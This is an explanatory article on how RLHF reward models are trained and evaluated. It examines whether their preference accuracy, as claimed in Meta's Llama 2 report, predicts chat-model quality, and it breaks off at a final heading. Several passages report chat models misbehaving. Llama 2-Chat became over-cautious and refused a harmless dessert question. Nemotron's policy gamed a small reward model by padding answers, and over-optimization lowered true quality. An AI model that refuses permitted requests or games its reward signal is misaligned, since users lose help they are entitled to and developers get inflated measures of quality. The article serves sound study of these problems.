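# Does reward-model accuracy predict chat-model quality, and should strong reward models be released for study?

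## How reward models are trained, tested and used

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to reflect how much people would like the answer. Developers use these scores to train the language model that writes a chatbot's answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a limited set of answers at the start. The reward model then scores answers in their place, because training involves far more answers than people could read.

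Errors in the reward model can end up in the chatbot, so developers want to assess a reward model before training a chatbot with it. They commonly check how often its scores agree with human choices it has not seen. Meta, in its 2023 report on Llama 2, called this accuracy one of the most important proxies for the quality of the finished chat model. Outsiders have had little evidence to check such claims against. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) notes that reward models receive far less attention than the chat models they help train. Some researchers argue that developers should release strong reward models for study.

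### One preference pair, from annotator to chat model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, and later work has largely followed the same basic steps. OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate those answers. This supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts and produced a model that could follow instructions passably. The next stage used human comparisons of answers, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one.

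Nathan Lambert gives an example of such a comparison in *Lecture 2* of his online course on RLHF. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks A, and the prompt and both answers, with A marked as better, become a preference pair. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which is quicker because a single ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

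To build the reward model, developers take a copy of the language model and replace its last layer, which normally outputs probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single number at the end of the answer. They then fit it to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning strengths into the odds of winning a comparison. Writing r(A) for the score of answer A:

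P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice:

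loss = −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse))

If the untrained reward model scores both sky answers at 0, the loss is 0.69. If training moves A to 1 and B to −1, the loss falls to 0.13. If the scores moved the other way, the loss would rise to 2.13, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes the most. Training repeats this over all the pairs, and the reward model gradually learns which features of answers correlate with human approval, whether or not those features were the annotators' reasons.

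In the last stage, the language model, which researchers call the policy during training, writes new answers and the reward model scores them. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, none with human labels. If the policy writes a third explanation of the blue sky, no annotator reads it. The reward model scores it based on what it learned from the pair above and thousands of others. Developers can then repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the improved policy's answers and fitting a new reward model, although most of the InstructGPT comparisons were of answers from the earlier supervised models.

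### Three ways of putting the scores to work

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. The language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the user sees the second. The language model's parameters don't change, because the reward model only filters answers after they are written. Developers can also train the language model to imitate the highest-scoring answers, a variant that Lambert calls rejection sampling and that the makers of Llama 2 used.

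Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the language model itself. The model, called the policy, writes an answer and the reward model scores it. PPO then makes answers that score better than expected more likely and those that score worse less likely. A second network, the value function, predicts the expected score. In InstructGPT, it started as a copy of the reward model. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for simulated robots and video games. It limits updates by clipping. Once an update has raised the probability of a better-than-expected action, or lowered that of a worse-than-expected one, by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, changing it further does not improve the training objective. On seven robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, the method averaged 0.82 with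 20% clipping and −0.39 with no limit on updates.

Clipping limits each step, but many small steps can still carry the policy a long way. RLHF therefore usually adds a penalty for distance from the starting point, so that PPO maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy produces y, π_start the same probability before this stage began, and β the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones.

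Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximizes the expression above gives each answer a probability proportional to π_start(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r gives β · log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels on subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

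loss = −log sigmoid( β · log(π(better)/π_start(better)) − β · log(π(worse)/π_start(worse)) )

Training on this loss raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, giving the most weight to pairs the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Training uses no sampling and no reinforcement learning loop. The trained policy is also a reward model, since anyone with both the policy and its starting point can compute the log ratio for any answer.

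DPO can still use a separate reward model to label its training data. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. A reward model scored all 16. The highest-scoring answer became the better one in a pair, and the worse one was drawn at random from the reward model's ranking. DPO then ran on these pairs as if people had labelled them. In this setup the reward model's errors reach the policy as wrong labels, whereas under PPO they reach it as wrong scores on its own latest answers.

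### What preference accuracy measures

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs, pairs kept back from training, in which the reward model scores the better answer higher:

accuracy = (pairs with r(better) > r(worse)) / (all pairs)

The following scores are invented.

| Pair | Better answer | Worse answer | Difference | Bradley-Terry probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
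| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | +1.7 | 85% | yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 52% | yes |
| 3 | −1.0 | −3.5 | +2.5 | 92% | yes |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 43% | no |
| 5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | +0.9 | 71% | yes |

The reward model ranks four of the five pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on the size of the gap, so pairs 2 and 3 count equally even though the model's preference is close to 50/50 on one and nearly certain on the other.

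A reward model that assigned random scores would prefer the better answer in half of all pairs, so chance accuracy on pairs is 50%. Some newer tests compare one good answer with three bad ones and count a success only if the good answer scores highest, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses this format because the lower chance accuracy leaves more room between guessing and a strong result. The format is also harder, because the good answer has to win three comparisons. A reward model that won each one 80% of the time would win all three only 51% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The true figure would usually be somewhat higher, because all three comparisons use the same score for the good answer. A score of 75% on the four-answer format is still a better result than 75% on comparable pairs.

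Disagreement among annotators limits the accuracy a reward model can reach. Suppose seven in ten annotators prefer answer A, and the test set records the choice of one annotator picked at random. A reward model that ranks A first will match the label 70% of the time, and no model can do better on that pair. Disagreement of this size is common. Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and had detailed written instructions.

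The rate at which annotators agree with one another gives a range for the highest accuracy a reward model can reach on their labels. If the annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, 72.6% agreement means that the best possible accuracy is also about 73%. If they split about 84 to 16 on every pair, the best possible accuracy is about 84%. Both figures assume that each label is the choice of one annotator drawn at random from the same pool. In a cross-validation test, InstructGPT's reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of annotators who had supplied their training data and 69.6% accurate for annotators who had not. With labels this noisy, 72% may be close to the best possible accuracy. Lambert and colleagues put the maximum lower still, between 60% and 70%, for the older public test sets from Anthropic and OpenAI.

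### RewardBench

Until 2024, researchers mostly tested reward models on pairs left over from earlier training projects. In March of that year the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, released RewardBench, the first widely used public test designed for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The designers avoided much of the disagreement problem by looking for pairs with a definite reason why one answer is better, such as a bug in the code or a false statement, so a good reward model should in principle get every pair right.

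| Section | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger model, or with a high rating | From a weaker model, or with a clearly lower rating |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Does what the prompt asks | Often looks polished but answers a slightly different prompt |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a dangerous request, or helps with a harmless one that contains alarming words | Complies with the dangerous request, or refuses the harmless one |
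| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or a reference solution in mathematics | Code with a bug or a wrong solution |

The reward model scores the two answers separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen answer scores higher. A section's score is the percentage of wins, with one adjustment: in Reasoning the mathematics items carry extra weight so that code and mathematics count equally. A fifth section, Prior Sets, averages accuracy on four of the older test sets and enters the total at half weight, partly because those labels are noisy. The best open model in the 2024 paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on Prior Sets. Its total was

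(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0

A single total makes a leaderboard possible, but it can hide large differences between categories. ArmoRM misjudged about 3% of the easy chat pairs and about 23% of the hard ones. Lambert and colleagues also tested chat models trained with DPO, using the log ratio as the score. These models did poorly on the older preference sets. Ai2's own tulu-2-dpo-70b, for example, scored 97.5 on Chat but 52.8 on Prior Sets, barely above chance.

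### Why accuracy became the usual yardstick

Developers care about the quality of the chat model, which reward-model accuracy doesn't measure directly. Researchers call the true standard of quality the gold reward. It is usually the judgement of people comparing finished answers, which is slow and expensive to collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, simulated this judgement instead. They took the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the gold standard, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then get a gold score for any answer at almost no cost, but that score was only a stand-in for human judgement.

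The direct test of a reward model with real people is to train a complete chat model on its scores and have human judges evaluate the result. The developer repeats this for every reward model under consideration. Frick and colleagues, who call this procedure "prohibitively expensive", carried it out for nine reward models and stopped there because of the cost. They needed nine training runs and collected 12,190 votes over six days on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The four main sections of RewardBench, by comparison, require a reward model to score 5,970 stored answers once. Nobody has to train a chat model or hire a judge, and two laboratories that run the test on the same reward model should get the same score.

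Because of that convenience, researchers still report accuracy even though the models they test have changed. *Beyond Rubrics* (June 2026) evaluates generative reward models, which are language models that give their verdict in text instead of returning a bare score. It still reports how often they pick the right answer on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. When Ai2 launched the first benchmark, its post *RewardBench* (2024) listed how a reward model's test results relate to the performance of chat models trained with it as one of the questions for future work.

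## What the Llama 2 report claimed and what it rested on

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Llama 2-Chat, a version trained for conversation. In the accompanying report, *Llama 2*, Hugo Touvron and colleagues call reward-model accuracy "one of the most important proxies for the final performance of Llama 2-Chat".

The Llama 2 report argues in two sentences that, "everything else being equal", an improvement in the reward model translates directly into an improvement in the chat model. The reason it gives is that researchers have not settled how to evaluate a model that writes free text, whereas the reward model's task of ranking answers "has no ambiguity".

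The first of these sentences explains why accuracy is easy to measure, but it gives no reason to think that a more accurate reward model trains a better chat model. Only evidence from chat models could show that. The condition in the second sentence narrows the claim to cases where a developer changes only the reward model and keeps the same starting model, prompts and training algorithm.

### How Meta trained its reward models

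Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the chat model and chose the better one. They also marked whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (a label that also covered "unsure"). Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last, and added public preference data.

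Helpfulness and safety can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb would help the person asking but would be unsafe. Meta therefore gave annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model for each. PPO used the safety score for prompts Meta tagged as risky and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

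Both reward models began as copies of the chat model, so that they would contain the same information. Touvron and colleagues feared that a mismatch could lead a reward model to favour invented facts.

Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF, V1 to V5. Up to V4, it used only rejection sampling, in which the model learns to imitate its own highest-scoring answers. After V4, it also ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling produced. Because each version wrote different answers from the last, Meta kept collecting comparisons of the newest answers and retraining the reward models on them. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on kinds of answers it has not seen.

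### The accuracy figures

Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. Each reward model's accuracy on these comparisons depended heavily on how strongly the annotator had preferred one answer.

| Reward model, on its own test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
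| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

Averaged over Meta's own and public test sets, the helpfulness model reached 70.6% accuracy and the safety model 64.3%. Nathan Lambert rounded the results to 65–70% overall and 80–90% on the clearest pairs. He wrote in Interconnects' *Llama 2* that the report's claim fitted his own view of RLHF. When Meta asked GPT-4 to choose between the two answers, its accuracy was 58.6% on the helpfulness set and 58.1% on the safety set.

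The overall figures are low largely because most pairs were close. In 82% of the safety comparisons, both answers were safe or both were unsafe, and the safety model was right less than 60% of the time on each kind. Where only the preferred answer was safe, it was right 94.3% of the time. Touvron and colleagues say that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model. This is more specific than their claim about accuracy in general, and they offer no experiment to support it.

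The Llama 2 report's tests of the training loss show that a reward model's overall accuracy can barely change while the model gets much better at catching unsafe answers. Adding a term for recognizing unsafe answers raised the safety model's accuracy only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but it raised the share of unsafe answers caught, at a fixed score threshold, from 73.0% to 90.4%.

Another change concerned the size of the score differences. Meta subtracted a margin m inside the usual loss:

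loss = −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse) − m)

The margin was larger when the annotator's preference was stronger, which pushed the reward model to score those answers further apart. Meta tried small margins of up to 1 and large ones of up to 3. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with the small ones and 62.9% with the large ones. But the large margins shifted the scores further towards the extremes, and Touvron and colleagues caution that PPO can be sensitive to such shifts. Two reward models with almost the same accuracy could therefore have different effects in training.

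The Llama 2 report makes its claim about reward-model accuracy at the end of a passage on scaling. Meta trained reward models of several sizes on increasing amounts of its data and plotted their accuracy. Larger models were more accurate when trained on similar amounts of data, and accuracy was still rising at the largest amount. Meta took this as a sign that more annotation would bring further gains. The curves are good evidence that more data and larger models raise accuracy, but they don't measure chat-model quality.

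Meta also checked the scores against human judgement. Three annotators rated the quality of answers on a seven-point scale, and the average reward score rose with the rating for both helpfulness and safety. Lambert noted in Interconnects that the error bars were still substantial. The result supports using the scores to grade single answers, although the reward models were trained only on pairs. The check did not include a comparison between more and less accurate reward models.

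### Why accuracy can fall as the chat model improves

Early in the project, one of the two answers was often plainly worse, but as the chat model improved, annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers. Over successive batches, the share of pairs marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply and the share marked "significantly better" fell.

This alone can lower accuracy, even if the reward model has not changed. Suppose that the four levels of preference, from strongest to weakest, make up 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% of an early batch, and 10%, 25%, 35% and 30% of a later one. These shares are invented, but the accuracies below are those of Meta's helpfulness model:

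early batch: 0.30 × 80.7 + 0.30 × 67.5 + 0.25 × 60.9 + 0.15 × 54.7 = 67.9%

later batch: 0.10 × 80.7 + 0.25 × 67.5 + 0.35 × 60.9 + 0.30 × 54.7 = 62.7%

Accuracy drops by five points even though the reward model is as good as before at every level. Annotators also agree less often on close pairs, so the highest accuracy any reward model could reach falls too.

A reward model can also lose accuracy because the chat model has started to write kinds of answers that were missing from the reward model's training data. This is a real fault, and more training data can repair it. A change in the mix of pairs can lower overall accuracy in the same way, but it doesn't affect accuracy within each level of preference, so comparing accuracy at each level helps to separate the two causes.

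Anthropic had seen the same pattern a year earlier. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested one reward model on three sets of answers of increasing quality. The reward model scored 74% on answers from Anthropic's earliest model, 70% on answers picked by best-of-n sampling and 67% on answers from models already trained with RLHF. It had trained on comparisons from all three sources, so unfamiliar answers probably don't explain the drop. The paper concluded that better answers are harder to tell apart.

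### Everything else was not equal

Meta's reward models and chat models improved over the same months, but so much else changed that the chat models' improvement cannot be credited to the reward models. The reward models had more data each week, and annotators moved from simple prompts to harder ones. Meta also changed which answers the chat model learned to imitate, and added PPO after V4.

Meta made that last change after V3, which had learned only from V2's answers, did worse than earlier versions at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines of poetry. Meta then included the best answers from all earlier versions, and reports that performance improved considerably. The choice of training answers had lowered and then raised the chat model's quality, regardless of the reward model's accuracy at the time.

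The parts of *Llama 2* on reward modelling, RLHF results and human evaluation describe no experiment that trained the same chat model with reward models of different accuracy, which would test the claim directly. They also give no correlation between accuracy and chat quality. Meta varied the amount of safety data in RLHF, which tested the effect of the data rather than of reward-model accuracy. With more safety data, the chat model refused more unsafe requests but also became more cautious with harmless ones, including a question about a dessert called "sex in a pan".

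To save time and money, Meta also used its latest reward models to compare candidate chat models at each stage, and brought in human judges only for major versions. This evidence can be circular. If a reward model overrates long answers, training makes the answers longer, and the same reward model then gives them higher scores.

Touvron and colleagues acknowledged this risk and looked for signs of it. They scored the chat models with a second reward model, trained on public data, and saw no divergence. They also compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT. Llama 2-Chat was ahead on both helpfulness and safety after V3, according to Meta's own reward models. Its lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, though the latest version still had a win rate above 60%. Human judges, working from a different set of about 4,000 prompts, were less favourable still. The 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of their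 comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%.

These checks are good evidence that Meta's whole process produced a competitive chat model. They cannot show how much the reward model's accuracy contributed, because every version went through the whole process.

The claim may still have held better for Meta than it would for many other developers. Malik and colleagues later found that accuracy on their benchmark strongly predicted results in best-of-n sampling, but that results in RLHF also depended on whether the reward model and the chat model came from the same family. Meta used rejection sampling, a close relative of best-of-n, for most versions of its chat model, and it built its reward models from its own chat models. A developer who downloads a reward model from a different family and uses it for PPO has neither advantage.

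### Earlier practice at OpenAI and Anthropic

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons than those with 6 billion. They used a 6-billion-parameter model anyway, because the larger ones were less stable in training and made PPO require far more compute. In preliminary experiments, the smaller ones led to equally strong chat models. OpenAI did, however, trust reward scores to judge models, as Meta later would. It used them to select its supervised models because it had found that they predicted human preferences better than the loss on held-out text did.

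Anthropic came closer to a controlled experiment. It trained one reward model on comparisons of answers from its earliest model, and another on an even mixture that included answers from later, better models. The two datasets were the same size, and Anthropic trained a chat model against each reward model with identical settings. Human raters clearly preferred the chat model from the mixture. Two-thirds of that mixture came from sources on which Anthropic's reward model had scored 70% and 67%, compared with 74% on the other source. Evidently, comparisons that lower a reward model's measured accuracy can still be more useful for training. However, the experiment varied the source of the data, and Anthropic did not present it as a test of accuracy.

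### What researchers and developers have reported since

Some later work assumed a link between accuracy and chat quality. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) evaluates reward models by test accuracy and assumes in a footnote that higher accuracy goes with better performance after RLHF. Tests of that assumption have been less encouraging. For example, *R-Align* (2026), a study of generative reward models, found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38.

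Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) treats the choice of a reward model as an open research question and qualifies Meta's claim. The developers ran RLHF with reward models of different sizes and tested the resulting chat models on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult user prompts. They found that RewardBench scores correlate with a reward model's overall quality, but a higher score does not necessarily lead to a better ArenaHard result. That result depended more on how easily the chat model could exploit the particular reward model.

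When the developers trained a chat model with their smallest reward model, which had 7 billion parameters, the chat model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, and the largest reward model also gave the best ArenaHard results after an adjustment for style. A benchmark score alone would not have given the developers these reasons to prefer a large reward model.

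This is stronger evidence on how to choose a reward model than anything in Meta's report, because it compares the chat models that different reward models produced. The comparison still relied on an automated benchmark and covered only one developer's models. The benefit of a larger reward model also depended on the task. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was about 3% higher with the 72-billion-parameter reward model than with the smallest one, while results on programming tests differed by less than 1%.

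## Why two equally accurate reward models can train different chat models

Nvidia found that a reward model with a higher benchmark score does not always train a better chat model. This is partly because preference accuracy measures how many pairs a reward model ranks correctly, but not which pairs it gets wrong or how far apart it scores the two answers in each pair. In one simple case these details make no difference, and a developer needs to know only the accuracy.

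### When accuracy is enough

Suppose a reward model's score is the gold reward plus random noise, where the gold reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed. We can then describe the reward model's quality with a single number, the correlation ρ between its scores and the gold reward. Without noise, ρ is 1, and it approaches 0 as the noise grows.

The correlation determines the accuracy. For two answers to the same prompt, the difference in gold reward and the difference in score are also normal, with the same correlation ρ. Picture the two differences as a random point on a plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The gold difference is positive on one side of a line through the centre, and the score difference is positive on one side of another such line. The angle between the two lines is arccos(ρ). The reward model ranks the pair wrongly when the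 point falls in either of the two wedges where the signs differ, and these wedges take up arccos(ρ)/π of the plane. Therefore

accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The same correlation determines how much best-of-n sampling gains. Let m_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest-scoring of n answers lies, on average, m_n standard deviations above the mean score. Its gold reward is only ρ times as far above the mean, because part of its lead is lucky noise:

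gain = ρ · m_n, in standard deviations of gold reward

For n = 16, m_n is about 1.77.

| Accuracy | Correlation ρ | Gain from best-of-16 | Gold reward gained per point of score gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 | 0.90 |

The last column, ρ², follows from a formula that Gao and colleagues derive for this kind of noise. At 80% accuracy, gold reward rises by 0.65 points for each one-point rise in the reward model's score.

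In this case the more accurate reward model always gives the better result, and two equally accurate ones are interchangeable. Selecting from more answers never makes the result worse either. At 80% accuracy, the gain grows from 1.43 with 16 answers to 2.62 with 1,000.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) computed the same relationship numerically in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* and compared it with trained reward models. Some of their reward models fell far from the predicted curve, which suggests that real errors are not just independent normal noise.

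### Mistakes at the top of the ranking

An invented example shows how it can matter which answers a reward model misranks. A policy writes one of four answers to a prompt, each with equal probability, and their gold rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Reward model A ranks them correctly except that it swaps the best two, while reward model B swaps only the worst two. Each ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 83%.

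In best-of-n sampling, the chance that a reward model's favourite answer is among the n samples is 1 − (3/4)^n. This is 44% for two samples and 99% for 16. Working out the chances for the other answers in the same way gives the average gold reward of the answer selected:

| Samples n | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 2.56 |
| 8 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
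| 16 | 2.01 | 2.99 |

With two samples, the reward models do equally well. Best-of-2 makes a single comparison, so every pair of different answers is equally likely to be compared, just as every pair counts equally towards accuracy. With 16 samples, the policy almost always writes the best answer at least once. B then selects it, while A selects the second best. B's mistake has almost no effect because B hardly ever selects either of the two worst answers.

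Heavy selection therefore depends on the top of the ranking, while accuracy averages over the whole ranking. The mismatch grows with the number of possible answers. For example, 100 answers form 4,950 pairs, so a reward model that swaps only the best two is still 99.98% accurate.

Reinforcement learning can favor high-scoring answers even more strongly than best-of-16 does. With no penalty for moving away from its starting point, a policy trained to convergence on A's scores would write only the answer worth 2, while one trained on B's would write only the answer worth 3.

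The values in A's column also fall after four samples, even though the selected answer's average score under A keeps rising. This is a small case of over-optimization, in which selecting from more samples makes the result worse.

### Why flat scores slow training down

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always the best possible choice for it. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy does not measure.

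For a simplified policy that has one adjustable parameter per answer, the update to the parameter for answer y is proportional to

π(y) · (r(y) − average score)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y. Suppose that the four answers above score 0, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 1.5, and the update for the best answer is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. If they score 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the ranking is still perfect but the update is only 0.00375. The policy starts to learn a hundred times more slowly.

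The gaps between scores can also affect the final policy, because the optimal policy under the KL penalty weights each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the penalty's strength. If β is 0.05, the optimal policy for the scores from 0 to 3 almost always writes the best answer. For the flat scores, it writes that answer 33% of the time, and its average gold reward is 1.75 instead of 3.

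Razin and colleagues measure flatness by reward variance. This is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the average score, taken over the answers that a given policy writes to a prompt:

Var(r) = average of (r(x, y) − average score for x)²

The variance of a reward model's scores equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers that the policy writes independently. The same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low one for another, because the two policies write different answers.

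Their main theorem gives a minimum training time. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, and let t be the time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by a chosen amount. Then

t ≥ C / V^(1/3)

where C depends on the chosen amount, the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. If C stays the same, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as to the reward model's own score, and it holds at any level of accuracy.

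The proof assumes that training moves in infinitely small steps along the exact gradient, but in practice developers estimate the gradient from a limited number of sampled answers. The theorem also guarantees only that a flat reward model makes progress slow, so progress may still be slow when the variance is high.

A second theorem compares reward models for a simplified policy with one parameter per answer. For any starting policy of this kind, training with some perfectly accurate reward model raises gold reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with some almost completely inaccurate one raises it quickly. The accurate model ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a high score and the rest low scores in the wrong order. Its ranking errors do little harm because the policy quickly learns to write the good answer.

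Razin and colleagues show that at almost every level of accuracy, some reward models train a chat model quickly and others slowly, so the slowness of some accurate models does not mean that accuracy is harmful. They also note that more accurate models are usually harder to exploit in long training runs.

### What the experiments on reward variance found

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers. Some answers came from the policy they were about to train, a version of the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia. The others came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by many models.

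They also built a sixth reward model that was perfectly accurate but flat. It used ArmoRM's scores, multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which kept the answers in the same order but almost removed the gaps between their scores. All reward variances below use a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
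|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that is simpler than PPO and uses less compute. The flattened reward model raised gold reward considerably more slowly than less accurate models did. Even ArmoRM, the model used to measure gold reward, did worse in the first couple of epochs than one of the imperfect models. The imperfect models' advantage shrank with longer training, because their gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

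After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the increase in gold reward was 0.83. For accuracy on UltraFeedback answers it was −0.51, so the more accurate reward models by that measure tended to do worse. Three further experiments used a 1-billion-parameter policy and gave weaker results:

| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy on own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Variance and accuracy averaged |
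|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-billion-parameter policy | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| 1-billion-parameter policy | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Same size, policy first imitated UltraFeedback answers | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Same size, another gold reward model | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |

Reward variance was a much better predictor of the score used in training, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98. The theory would suggest this, because high variance helps the policy raise its score. But a higher score is only useful if the reward model is right about which answers are good. The average of variance and accuracy did better than either alone in every experiment, although in the third it was hardly better than variance.

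Each correlation is based on only six reward models, one of them artificial. In the main experiment, the five ordinary reward models ranked in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own answers. Only the flattened model did not fit this pattern. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor choice, but weaker evidence that differences in variance explain the results of ordinary reward models.

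### Does normalizing the rewards solve the problem?

Developers often rescale rewards during training. If a reward model's scores are too close together on every prompt, multiplying them all by the same number restores the gaps. But if the scores are too close together on only some prompts, dividing a whole batch by its standard deviation doesn't help, because the gaps on those prompts stay small relative to the rest.

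Razin and colleagues' flattened model has this fault. They normalized each reward model's scores with one mean and one standard deviation, calculated from 5,000 answers to 500 prompts, but half of the prompts still gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

Normalizing each prompt separately would completely fix this artificial model, because it would undo the multiplication by 0.001. An ordinary reward model is harder to fix. When it gives two answers nearly the same score, their order is often little better than random. Meta's helpfulness model, for example, did little better than chance on the pairs that annotators found hardest to separate. Normalizing would enlarge these small gaps, so an unreliable ranking would influence training as much as a reliable one.

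When each prompt has two answers, dividing their rewards by the standard deviation removes information about the size of the gap between them. The policy learns only which answer scored higher, so the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers matters much more. The theorem on reward variance is about rewards that are not rescaled this way, so it does not directly cover this case.

Razin and colleagues also caution that scaling up the rewards may not help. When the true gradient is small, an estimate from a few sampled answers may be mostly noise, and larger rewards amplify that noise along with the gradient. In their preliminary experiments, scaling up the rewards did not change the results. They instead suggest training reward models to score answers further apart, as Meta tried to do with its margin.

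### The best reward model depends on the policy

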